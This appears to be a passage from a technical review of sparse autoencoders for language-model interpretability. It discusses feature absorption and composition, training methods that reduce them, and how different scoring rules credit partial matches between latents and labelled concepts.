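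Anders and colleagues ran into the same problem when they added a penalty on similar decoder directions to the training loss. The diagonals are as far apart as the original features, so the penalty did not favor either set. A version that used absolute similarities sometimes made the problem worse by leaving two latents stuck in the same direction.

Jin and colleagues report that their training method gives a much lower score than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and a slightly lower one than OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder directions. The result was stable over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B, so it is good evidence that the directions overlap less. But stability doesn't show whether the overlap came from composition, absorption or duplication. For designs such as OrtSAE, the score also largely measures what the training penalty already targets.

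### Testing a combination with labels

A more direct test needs labels for both concepts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) provide a template in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They labelled each sentence with the repeated name, the other name and which of the two came first.

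Makelov and colleagues scored latents by F1 against each label separately, against combinations such as "the answer is Mary and her name comes first", and against groups of names. They then gave each latent the description with the highest F1. A latent that responds to Mary only in one position can therefore get an accurate description, instead of counting as a poor "Mary" latent. To check whether the described latents mattered for the model's behavior, they kept only those with an F1 of at least 0.6, which often preserved much of the model's performance on the task.

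For two concepts such as "blue" and "square", the test needs four groups of inputs. The pattern of firing then distinguishes several cases that decoder similarity confuses:

| Latent | Blue, not square | Square, not blue | Blue square | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| "Blue square" | silent | silent | fires | silent |
| "Blue", with blue squares absorbed | fires | silent | silent | silent |
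| "Blue or square" | fires | fires | fires | silent |

Real latents will be less tidy. Suppose we have 900 images, 100 for each combination of three colours and three shapes. A latent fires on 90 of the blue squares, 5 of the 200 other blue shapes, 5 of the 200 other squares and nothing else. Its F1 is 0.90 for "blue square" but only 0.48 for "blue" or "square" alone, so "blue square" is clearly the best description.

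The groups with only one of the concepts are essential, because if the images contained only blue squares and red circles, all three descriptions would fit equally well. The strength of each concept should vary too, since some encoders that seem to detect a combination actually respond to the total evidence for its concepts. A latent that adds up evidence for blue and square and fires above a threshold will also fire on a circle that is blue enough.

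Whether a latent fires depends only on the encoder. To check that the decoder also carries both concepts, we could measure how much the latent contributes to a probe for blue and to a probe for square when the input is a blue square. The SAEBench absorption test does this for one concept at a time.

The main obstacle is the number of combinations. A list of 100 concepts contains 4,950 pairs, and each pair needs examples in all four groups. If researchers try many descriptions on the same data, some will also fit by chance, so they should choose a latent's description on one set of examples and calculate its F1 on another.

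### When a combination is a concept of its own

These tests can show that a latent responds to blue squares, but not whether combining the two concepts is a mistake. People have single words for many combinations of concepts, and a model may have single features for some of them.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a way to make this distinction. They assume that a model builds each representation by adding up a few features, which they call atoms, from a large fixed set. They prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained with suitable sparsity recover the most common atoms, and that wider SAEs recover more of them.

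They explain the result with the invented word "sidewalktree", which could save effort for someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful as long as the two sometimes occur apart. The theorem therefore requires every atom to appear without each of the others reasonably often. If two atoms always occur together in the training data, no method can separate them. This is essentially the objection to the first dataset of Anders and colleagues.

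The theory also explains why nine combined latents work so well for the coloured shapes. Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer active latents than the atoms need, but their proof assumes that the atoms occur in all combinations and at freely varying strengths. The coloured shapes break both conditions, since nothing is both blue and red, and every strength is 1. The theorem about SAEs also assumes that they can use as many active latents as an input has atoms and that there is no L1 penalty, so combining two atoms has no advantage. In this theory, composition results from too few latents or too strict a limit on how many can fire.

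Peng and colleagues tested the theory with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match in each of the five wider SAEs. We would expect far fewer matches if widening an SAE always turned general latents into latents for combinations of concepts.

They also followed a latent for text beginning with "a" as the dictionary grew. These are the shares of texts with each two-letter beginning on which it fired:

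| Latents in the SAE | Active per text | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, the decoder directions of the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each combined the two-letter beginning and the single letter "a". Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. In the widest SAE, the general latent again fired on nearly all the texts, alongside latents for the two-letter beginnings. The median similarity between the decoder directions of these prefix latents was 0.144 in an SAE with about 32,000 latents and 0.008 in the widest one.

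Width may not be the reason, however, because the widest SAE also had more active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs the same number of active latents, the dip in the "a" latent disappeared. This helps reconcile their results with those of Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs grew from 768 to 49,152 latents while the L0 rose only from 35 to 42. Combinations should be most useful when an SAE has more latents but almost the same limit on how many can fire at once.

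The evidence for the theory is weaker for pairs such as "blue" and "square", because the tests with labelled concepts used letters, places and species, where one concept implies another. In the analysis of molecules, Peng and colleagues also used the widest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms, so those latents look pure by definition. They have not yet tested the theory on the residual stream, where most work on absorption has taken place.

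Still, the theory suggests two questions about a combined latent. The simpler one is whether its parts occur separately in the training data. If they almost never do, there may be no basis for calling the parts more real than the combination.

The model may or may not represent anything beyond the parts of a combination. If its activation for a blue square is $b + s$, then a "blue square" latent is a convenient code for two features. But the activation might be $b + s + q$, where $q$ is a direction that appears only when the two features occur together. The phrase "hot dog" probably works like this, since its meaning is not the sum of "hot" and "dog". In that case, a latent for $q$ would correspond to a real feature of the model, and a dictionary without one would be incomplete.

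With labelled examples, we could estimate the average contribution of each colour and each shape, subtract both from the activations, and train a probe to find blue squares in what remains. If the probe does no better than chance on new examples, we have no evidence of a separate $q$. We might be able to use the same approach to test whether the 45 percent of variance that the meta-SAE left unexplained contains anything specific to Einstein.

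## How training methods change the number of partial matches

If a better training method removed partial matches, we would need rules for scoring them only until researchers adopted it. The broadest comparison is SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, absorption clearly increased for six of the designs as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. It increased only slightly for the seventh, the Matryoshka SAE, which also had the least absorption at the usual L0 of 40 to 200. A higher L0 reduced absorption. In Gemma Scope's SAEs, absorption also increased with width, up to a million latents.

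SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably have less absorption. The p-annealing design consistently had less absorption than the Gated SAE but reconstructed the activations less well.

SAEBench also ranks ordinary ReLU SAEs last on absorption, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues found low absorption rates in theirs. The scoring rules may explain the difference. SAEBench's permissive settings can count ordinary misses as absorption, and the ReLU SAEs it tested had many such misses at a low L0.

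### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In the L1 proof, the parent's encoder subtracts the child's direction but its decoder does not. Tied weights rule this out by using one vector for both. With the parent's direction $u$ and the child's $v$, a tied SAE can still reconstruct every input exactly if its two latents stay at right angles:

$$w_{parent} = \frac{u - d\,v}{\sqrt{1+d^2}} \qquad w_{child} = \frac{v + d\,u}{\sqrt{1+d^2}}$$

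At $d=1$, the parent's latent is silent when both features are present, as in full absorption, but with tied weights the child's latent also fires when the parent appears alone. At the toy model's frequencies, this raises the average sparsity penalty from 0.30 to 0.35, whereas absorption with untied weights lowers it to 0.27. Absorption with tied weights lowers the penalty only if the child is present in more than about 41 percent of the parent's cases. Tying should therefore prevent "short" from absorbing "starts with S", but it should not prevent absorption by a child that is present in most of the parent's cases.

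This calculation leaves out biases and overlapping features. In a real model, an untied encoder can also subtract interference from similar features, so tying the encoder and decoder weights has a drawback. SAEBench does not test tied weights, because Karvonen and colleagues start with matching weights but let them diverge during training.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a looser constraint, a penalty on overlap between one latent's encoder and another's decoder. In the L1 proof, this penalty has no effect on absorption, because the parent's encoder, $u - d\,v$, is at right angles to the child's decoder, $v + d\,u$, for every $d$. The design also penalises the reconstruction error from its top-level latents alone, which is closer to how Matryoshka SAEs work.

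### Matryoshka SAEs and hedging

A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls, and each must reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. If $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert a - \hat{a}_m \rVert^2$$

Bussmann and colleagues used dictionary sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 in their main experiment on Gemma-2-2B. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S", and only a larger one has a latent for "short". If the S latent does not fire on "short", the smallest dictionary loses the S direction on that word, because it does not contain the "short" latent that could supply it.

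In the two-feature example, absorption of strength $d$ increases the inner dictionary's error by $p_{11}d^2$ and reduces the sparsity penalty by $\lambda p_{11}d$. The sum of error and penalty is lowest at $d = \lambda/2$. With an L1 penalty, nesting should therefore make absorption much weaker but not eliminate it.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same width. It needed one main latent per letter instead of three, but it explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72 and took about 50 percent longer to train. In a separate comparison with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42 percent of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder directions and 55 percent in the BatchTopK ones, which suggests that fewer of the Matryoshka latents shared parts.

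Bussmann and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraint. Using three dictionaries instead of five, or giving the smaller ones less weight in the loss, improved the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations but increased absorption. Using ten dictionaries reduced absorption slightly and made the predictions considerably worse.

Nesting protects a general latent from absorption by a more specific one only if some dictionary contains the general latent but not the specific one. The largest dictionary adds 34,816 latents to the one before it, over half of the total. If both latents are among these, no smaller dictionary contains either, and training favors absorption as much as in an ordinary SAE. First letters are common, so their latents are probably in the smaller dictionaries. A low absorption score for first letters may therefore overstate the protection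 for rarer general concepts.

The inner dictionaries are also narrow, which is the condition for feature hedging, the mixing of correlated features that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso described. The smallest has fewer latents than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations. Suppose that it contains the parent's latent but not the child's, and that this latent fires at 1 whenever the parent is present. If its decoder direction is $u + c\,v$, the inner dictionary's average error is

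$$p_{10}\,c^2 + p_{11}(1-c)^2$$

This is lowest at $c = p_{11}/(p_{10}+p_{11})$, or 0.20 in the toy model. The latent includes some of the child because the inner dictionary has no other way to represent it. The full dictionary discourages including the child, because its latent for the child cannot remove the excess when the parent appears alone. With equal weight on both dictionaries, the best value of $c$ falls to 0.11. The latent still fires on all the right cases, so its recall is unchanged, but it adds some of the child's direction to inputs without the child.

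One experiment by Bussmann and colleagues fits this account. They stopped the larger dictionaries from influencing how the smaller ones trained, which in the example would raise $c$ from 0.11 to 0.20. This reduced absorption at low L0 but worsened k-sparse probing results. Hedging could explain this, though they did not measure hedging. In their toy model, the Matryoshka latents matched the true features with only slight mixing.

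Hedging therefore probably affects the inner dictionaries, but these results do not show how strongly in Gemma. Changing L0 instead carries a similar risk. In the toy models in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an incorrect L0 makes latents mix correlated features, and decoder directions overlap least at the true L0.

### Penalising similar decoder directions

An absorbing latent's decoder direction overlaps with its parent's, and composed latents such as "blue square" and "blue circle" overlap with each other. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on this overlap to a BatchTopK SAE. At each training step, the method randomly divides the latents into groups of 8,192, finds the most similar latent to each one within its group, and penalises the square of that similarity. Grouping avoids comparing every pair in the dictionary.

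These are their results at layer 20 of two models, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70:

| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
| | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

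OrtSAE removed more than half of the absorption and lost less than one percentage point of explained variance. Matryoshka removed about 85 to 93 percent of the absorption but lost three to five points. In another timing test, versions of OrtSAE that compute the penalty only every fifth step took 4 to 11 percent longer to train than BatchTopK, and Matryoshka took 15 percent longer.

The composition column gives the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE explains. This share could be about 0.25 even if no two directions shared a part, because the meta-SAE has a quarter as many latents as the SAE and could copy a quarter of the directions exactly. If we take 0.25 as the floor, OrtSAE's drop from 0.490 to 0.340 on Gemma removes about 60 percent of the share that could indicate composition.

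On Gemma, the average similarity between a decoder direction and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.354 to 0.112, but OrtSAE's penalty targets almost exactly this quantity. The penalty targets the meta-SAE measure less directly, though that measure should also improve when directions overlap less. First-letter absorption is a more independent test because it uses labels and a probe that are not used in training.

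Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, adds a term to the loss that is computed over a whole batch of inputs. For each latent, they treat its activations across the batch as a vector and take that vector's length. They add the length for the latent with the most similar decoder direction, then multiply the sum by the square of the similarity between the two directions.

We can calculate each part for a batch of 100 inputs at the toy model's frequencies, where the parent appears alone in 20 and with the child in 5. Decoder directions have length 1:

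| | $d=0$ | $d=1/3$ | $d=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L1 cost | 30.0 | 28.6 | 27.1 |
| Sum of the two lengths | 7.24 | 7.07 | 7.63 |
| Squared decoder similarity | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C²R penalty (product of the last two) | 0 | 0.71 | 3.82 |

The sum of lengths penalises full absorption, as Jin and colleagues intended, but it is lowest at a partial absorption of one third. This is consistent with their proof, which guarantees that the sum rises with absorption only above a threshold strength. They found that 88.1 percent of 4,555 absorbing pairs in their trained SAEs were above this threshold, which would be about 0.10 for the median pair. Below the threshold, only the similarity factor favours removing the remaining absorption, so C²R depends on much the same pressure as OrtSAE.

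They compared the methods at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100, over five training runs each. The output score measures how well the model's predictions survive when the reconstruction replaces its activations, and 1 is perfect:

| SAE | Output score | Decoder similarity | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.962 | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 |
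| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.963 | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds without worsening the model's predictions. Matryoshka's absorption rate is clearly lower, although Jin and colleagues describe C²R as consistently the best on absorption in these runs. Elsewhere they limit the claim to methods that preserve reconstruction, which is more accurate, but Matryoshka's output score is only 0.003 lower here. The ranges for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so their order is uncertain. C²R ranks first on decoder similarity, again partly because of what its training penalizes.

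Penalties on similarity could also do harm, because some of the model's own features may point in similar directions when their meanings are related, and training would push their latents apart. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress such legitimate features. They chose the strongest penalty that did not worsen reconstruction. Doubling it reduced absorption further but began to worsen reconstruction.

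### Changing the structure of the dictionary

A *Tree SAE* assigns latents to parents and allows a latent to fire only if its parent does. This makes complete absorption impossible within an assigned pair, because the child can't fire in place of its parent. The SAE also uses a nested reconstruction loss like Matryoshka's and periodically moves latents that never fire to parents that need more children.

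The rule still allows absorption in two ways. First, a parent satisfies the rule by firing at any strength above zero, so it can still be partially absorbed. Second, each latent has only one parent, but "short" implies both "starts with S" and "adjective". If the tree puts "short" under "adjective", the latent for "short" can still absorb "starts with S".

The experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 32 to 80. Tree SAEs had much less absorption than TopK SAEs and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs. On decoder similarity they were slightly worse than Matryoshka but much better than TopK. They reconstructed activations better than both, but more of their latents never fired. The absorption scores could understate absorption, because the test treats a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. Even a latent with perfect precision fails this test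 when its recall is below 25 percent. If the average excludes letters without such a latent, it also excludes some of the worst cases of absorption.

The paper's main result is that Tree SAEs contain many more genuine parent-child pairs than the alternatives. A pair counts as genuine only if the child fires almost only when its parent does and both latents' decoder directions are among the five closest to a probe for the child's concept. The Tree SAE architecture enforces the first condition and the loss encourages the second, so this measure is again close to the training objective.

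*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces single latents with groups that can each use several decoder directions. The SAE limits how many groups are active, so using another direction within an active group does not count toward this limit. A group could therefore represent both a general concept and its specific cases.

Directions are grouped because some concepts may not have a single direction. In Mistral-7B, an open language model, the months of the year form a ring in activation space. If only one ordinary latent can fire per month, each covers a small arc of the ring, and halving the allowed error requires roughly twice as many latents. Two latents that fire together can cover the whole plane, but the paper proves that an L1 penalty still rewards adding more directions. In the experiment, 77 latents in an ordinary SAE responded to month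 names, compared with 8 groups. The comparison favours the groups somewhat, because each contains several directions.

The paper's absorption test on families of related concepts in GPT-2 uses the strict thresholds described earlier. With matched budgets, the grouped SAEs showed less absorption and predicted which member of a family was present more accurately from a few coordinates, but they reconstructed activations less well. This is evidence that a remedy for absorption can work on concepts other than spelling. However, a match to a group differs from a match to a latent, because if a group fires for every month, we still have to read its coordinates to tell whether the month is May.

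### How much absorption remains

None of these methods has eliminated absorption in a real model. The lowest rate in the comparisons above is Matryoshka's 0.015 on Gemma-2-2B. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that latents in a Matryoshka SAE can remain redundant or composed. SAEBench's published settings also count accidental contributions, so a score of exactly zero may not be possible with them.

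The remaining absorption is also hard to compare between papers. For BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate was 0.49 in the Matryoshka paper, 0.22 in the OrtSAE experiment at layer 20 and 0.19 in the C²R runs. These experiments differed in L0, layer and training data. Matryoshka's rate of 0.05 at an L0 of 40 may therefore be a greater improvement than its rate of 0.036 at an L0 of 100.

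The evidence on composition is weaker because these studies mostly measure overlap between decoder directions instead of testing latents on labelled combinations such as blue squares.

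## Scoring rules for partial matches

No training method has removed partial matches completely, so every coverage figure depends on how much credit partial matches get. Researchers use different rules for assigning this credit, and we can compare them by applying each one to the same hypothetical dictionary, which has some gaps that look like absorption and some composed latents.

### A dictionary with two imperfect matches

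Suppose the SAE comes from a model that handles both text and images, and that our list has two concepts, "starts with S" and "blue".

The test text has 10,000 tokens, of which 1,000 start with S. The main latent fires on 850 of these and on 50 other tokens, so its precision is 0.944, its recall 0.85 and its F1 0.895. Ten more latents each respond to a single word, such as "short". Each fires on 12 of the main latent's 150 misses and on nothing else. If we count a token as detected when any of the eleven latents fires, this union has 970 hits, 50 false alarms and 30 misses, which gives an F1 of 0.960.

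The test set also has 10,000 images, and 900 of them show a blue shape: 300 squares, 300 circles and 300 triangles. The dictionary has no general latent for blue, but it has a perfect latent for each of the three combinations. As a detector of blue, each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third, so its F1 is 0.5. The union of the three detects every blue shape with no false positives, so its F1 is 1.0.

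The ten word latents raise F1 to 0.960 whether or not their decoders supply the S direction, so the increase is not evidence of absorption. Only a test that uses the decoders, such as the projection-based score, could provide such evidence.

### Credit for the best single latent

The simplest rules use only the best latent for each concept. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, count a concept as found if a latent's F1 is above 0.5. By that rule, our dictionary contains "starts with S" but not "blue", whose best F1 is exactly 0.5, so its coverage is 50 percent. Makelov and colleagues accepted an F1 of exactly 0.5 when they counted how many names had a latent, which would raise our coverage to 100 percent. A cut-off of 0.9 would fail both concepts. Few real concepts will score exactly 0.5, but any cut-off there gives a concept at 0.51 the same credit as one at 0.99, and gives none to a concept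 at 0.49.

Graded credit avoids this. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on small language models that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. A program can label every position in these games, so the researchers could test for 768 chess properties such as "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of 12 types of piece on each of 64 squares. Their coverage score is the average, over all properties $g$ in a list $G$, of the F1 of the best latent:

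$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F1(\text{latent } i \text{ at cut-off } t,\ g)$$

A latent counts as firing when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum, called the cut-off. Of the ten cut-offs tried, from 0 to 0.9, the best was usually 0.2 or less. If we keep the cut-off at zero, our dictionary scores 0.895 for "starts with S", 0.5 for "blue", and 0.697 overall.

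An F1 of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how common the concept is. A latent that fired on every token would have an F1 of only 0.18 for "starts with S", because 90 percent of its firings would be wrong. But for a concept present in half of all inputs, the same useless latent would reach 0.67 and pass Simon and Zou's cut-off, as it would for any concept present in more than a third of inputs.

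The credit for composed latents also depends on how many combinations there are. A latent with perfect precision and recall $r$ has an F1 of $2r/(1+r)$. With three equally common shapes, $r$ is 1/3 and the F1 is 0.5, but with ten shapes the F1 falls to 0.18. The score for "blue" would therefore fall if we added more shapes to the test images, even if the SAE had a perfect latent for every new combination.

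### Separating a class from everything else

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a more lenient measure. It is the probability that a latent fires more strongly on a random example of the concept than on a random example of anything else, with ties counting as half. A latent at chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If we consider only whether a latent fires and not how strongly,

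$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{recall} - \text{false alarm rate})$$

where the false alarm rate is the share of negative examples on which the latent fires. The main S latent scores 0.922. The "blue square" latent scores 0.667, because it fires on a third of the blue shapes and on nothing else. With a cut-off of 0.60, both concepts count as covered, and a single "blue square" latent would be enough even if the dictionary had nothing for the other blue shapes.

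AUROC doesn't depend on how common a concept is, so it can hide very low precision. A latent that fired on 300 of the 1,000 S-words and 900 of the 9,000 other tokens would have an AUROC of 0.60, but three quarters of its firings would be wrong and its F1 would be 0.27.

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used AUROC to count covered concepts in satellite data. Google's AlphaEarth model represents each 10-metre square of land as an embedding of 64 numbers. The researchers trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on these embeddings, with about 16 active per square. They compared the latents with 159 classes from published maps, such as cropland, glaciers and soil types. A class counted as covered if at least one latent reached the AUROC cut-off. They also gave credit to latents that marked a class by being inactive on it.

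| Representation | Units | Classes covered at 0.60 | Classes covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AlphaEarth embedding | 64 | 151 | 147 |
| Principal components of the embedding | 64 | 153 | 143 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 1,024 | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 1,024 | 140 | 116 |
| ReLU SAE | 1,024 | 111 | 87 |
| BatchTopK SAE with a frozen random decoder | 1,024 | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 1,024 | 120 | 88 |

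The original embedding covers more classes than any of the SAEs, although its units are much harder to interpret. When Benson and colleagues sorted the classes into 20 groups, such as water and forest, a typical unit in the original embedding separated 12 of the groups from everything else. In the Matryoshka SAE, 88 percent of the latents in use matched at most one group, and most of those matched none. The coverage count does not penalize units that respond to many unrelated classes.

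The random dictionary covers 120 of the 159 classes without training, more than the trained ReLU SAE at a cut-off of 0.60, so a count of 120 is not impressive on its own. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

The rule also gives low scores to latents that split a class between them. In a sparse code, a latent must fire on at least 30 percent of a class to score 0.65, and on at least 20 percent to score 0.60. If six regional latents shared a type of forest equally, each would score at most 0.58 and that type would count as missing. Benson and colleagues found regional latents like these, including one mainly for tropical rainforest and another mainly for subarctic and other cold-climate forests.

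They warn against the alternative of crediting each unit only for its best class. The original embedding has only 64 units, so under that rule it could cover at most 64 of the 159 classes. The SAEs would appear to have an advantage that came entirely from the counting rule.

### Pooling latents with high precision

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used a second score, board reconstruction, that combines latents. They expected many useful latents to respond to common configurations of pieces. For example, a latent for "white knight on f3 and white pawn on e4" would have perfect precision but low recall for each piece.

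Board reconstruction first uses 1,000 games to find all the latents with a precision of at least 0.95 for each property. In another 1,000 games, it predicts that a property is present whenever any of the latents found for that property fires. It then compares the predicted board with the real one, calculates an F1 score for each position and averages these scores.

We can apply the same rule to one concept at a time. All three blue latents qualify, and together they get an F1 of 1.0. The main S latent narrowly fails to qualify, with a precision of 0.944. That leaves only the ten word latents, which detect 120 of the 1,000 S-words, so the F1 for "starts with S" is 0.21.

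This reverses the order of the two concepts, and the result is fragile. Suppose a slightly higher firing cut-off removed six of the main latent's 50 false alarms and none of its hits. Its precision would rise to 0.951, it would join the pool, and F1 would rise from 0.21 to 0.96. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues try several firing cut-offs, which makes such accidents less likely. They also note that other ways of recovering the board from the latents may give qualitatively different results.

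### Counting regions instead of tokens

Some recall figures are low because the labels cover more tokens than the latent needs to mark. Simon and Zou compared SAE latents from ESM-2, a protein language model whose tokens are amino acids, with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. Many annotations cover a whole domain, a section of the protein that may be hundreds of amino acids long.

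One latent fired on the same two positions in all 45 tyrosine recombinase domains in the test set, with no false positives. Its recall was 0.011 because it did not fire on the domains' other amino acids. Simon and Zou therefore calculate precision per amino acid and recall per domain. One correct firing anywhere in a domain counts as detecting it, so this latent's recall becomes 1.0 and its F1 rises from 0.02 to 1.0.

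The best latent for each concept was chosen on 25,000 proteins and tested on another 25,000. With an F1 cut-off of 0.5, SAE latents matched up to 143 concepts, compared with 15 for the model's own neurons. SAEs trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights matched none, so the lenient recall does not by itself produce matches. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the rule to 476 concepts in two sizes of the same model. SAEs for the 3-billion-parameter model covered 233 concepts, while SAEs for the 8-million-parameter model covered 72 or 95, depending on the design. A low count may therefore reflect the model more than the SAE.

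Regional recall makes no difference to our two concepts because it only helps when a latent marks part of an instance, and absorption and composition make a latent miss whole instances. Each S-word is a single token, so the main latent still misses 150 of them. For "blue", the natural region is a whole shape. The "blue square" latent would get credit for a square even if it fired on just one corner, but it would still miss every blue circle and triangle.

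Scoring over regions that are too large could hide these misses. Suppose we divided the text into passages of 100 tokens, each containing about ten S-words, and counted a passage as found if the main latent fired on at least one of its S-words. Even if the latent missed 15 percent of S-words, recall would be close to 1. The latent could fail to fire on every occurrence of "short" without affecting the score.

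### Changing the label

We can look for a label that describes a latent better than "blue" does, instead of giving the latent partial credit for "blue". Mu and Andreas (2020) developed this approach for individual neurons in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They combine concepts from a labelled list with AND, OR and NOT, and score each formula by intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs where both the formula and the neuron are active divided by the number where at least one is. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they start with single concepts, add one concept at a time and keep the ten best formulas at each step.

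In an image model with 512 neurons in its final convolutional layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, which is still a poor fit. One neuron had the single-concept label "bullring", but a longer formula showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

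Their method keeps only ten candidates at each step, so it can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) instead calculates limits on how well a formula can fit, aiming to find one that is certain to be the best.

In our dictionary, the label "blue AND square" has an IoU of 1, compared with 0.33 for "blue". The main S latent has an IoU of 0.81 with "starts with S". If the list also contains the ten words, we can extend the label to "starts with S AND NOT short" and exclude the other nine in the same way, which raises the IoU to 0.91. Mu and Andreas found some neurons with labels of this form, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". But the S label combines eleven concepts, one more than they allowed for images, and a real letter latent may have dozens of exceptions.

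Makelov and colleagues note that this approach is limited because the label that best fits any latent is a list of the inputs on which it fires. A useful label must therefore also be simple, and simplicity is harder to define than fit. In their search, they allowed a label to combine up to 10 names for SAEs trained on their task and up to 30 for SAEs trained on general web text.

Formulas also describe latents, while coverage is about concepts. We can label three latents perfectly and still not know whether the dictionary contains "blue". Counting every concept that appears in a formula doesn't solve this, because the neuron for water that isn't blue would then count towards "blue".

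### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

Klotz and colleagues keep the original concept and look for a small group of latents that matches it. Their method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), reduces each latent to firing or silent and builds the group one latent at a time:

1. Start with all examples of the concept as uncovered and the group empty.
2. Choose the latent that best fits the uncovered examples.
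3. Treat an input as detected if any latent chosen so far fires on it, which is a logical OR.
4. If this does not raise the F1 for the whole concept, drop the new latent and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the latent, remove the examples it covers and return to step 2, up to a maximum of $k$ latents.

By default, $k$ is 3 and the score in step 2 is $F_{0.5}$, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

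$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The extra weight on precision makes sense because later latents can add missing cases but cannot remove false alarms. Suppose our dictionary also had a latent that fired on all 900 blue shapes and on 900 red ones. Its F1 would be 0.67, compared with 0.5 for "blue square". If we chose by F1, we would pick this latent first and stop at 0.67, because no blue shapes would be left to cover. With $F_{0.5}$, "blue square" scores higher, at 0.71 compared with 0.56, so we would pick it first and could then find the other two combinations.

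On our dictionary without that extra latent, it works as follows:

| Concept | Step | Latent chosen | $F_{0.5}$ on uncovered examples | Total hits | F1 of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | 1 | main latent | 0.92 | 850 | 0.895 |
| | 2 | a word latent | 0.30 | 862 | 0.902 |
| | 3 | a word latent | 0.32 | 874 | 0.909 |
| | 11 (if $k$ allows) | the last word latent | 0.67 | 970 | 0.960 |
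| "Blue" | 1 | "blue square" | 0.71 | 300 | 0.50 |
| | 2 | "blue circle" | 0.83 | 600 | 0.80 |
| | 3 | "blue triangle" | 1.00 | 900 | 1.00 |

With the default of three latents, "blue" gets full credit and "starts with S" gets 0.909. The score for "blue" is partly luck, since there are also three shapes. With ten equally common shapes, three latents would reach an F1 of only 0.46.

The stopping rule is permissive. A new latent raises F1 whenever the share of its new firings that are correct exceeds half the current F1. Once the S group has reached 0.960, that share only needs to exceed 48 percent. A latent that added 20 S-words and 20 false alarms would still join the group, and F1 would rise slightly to 0.961.

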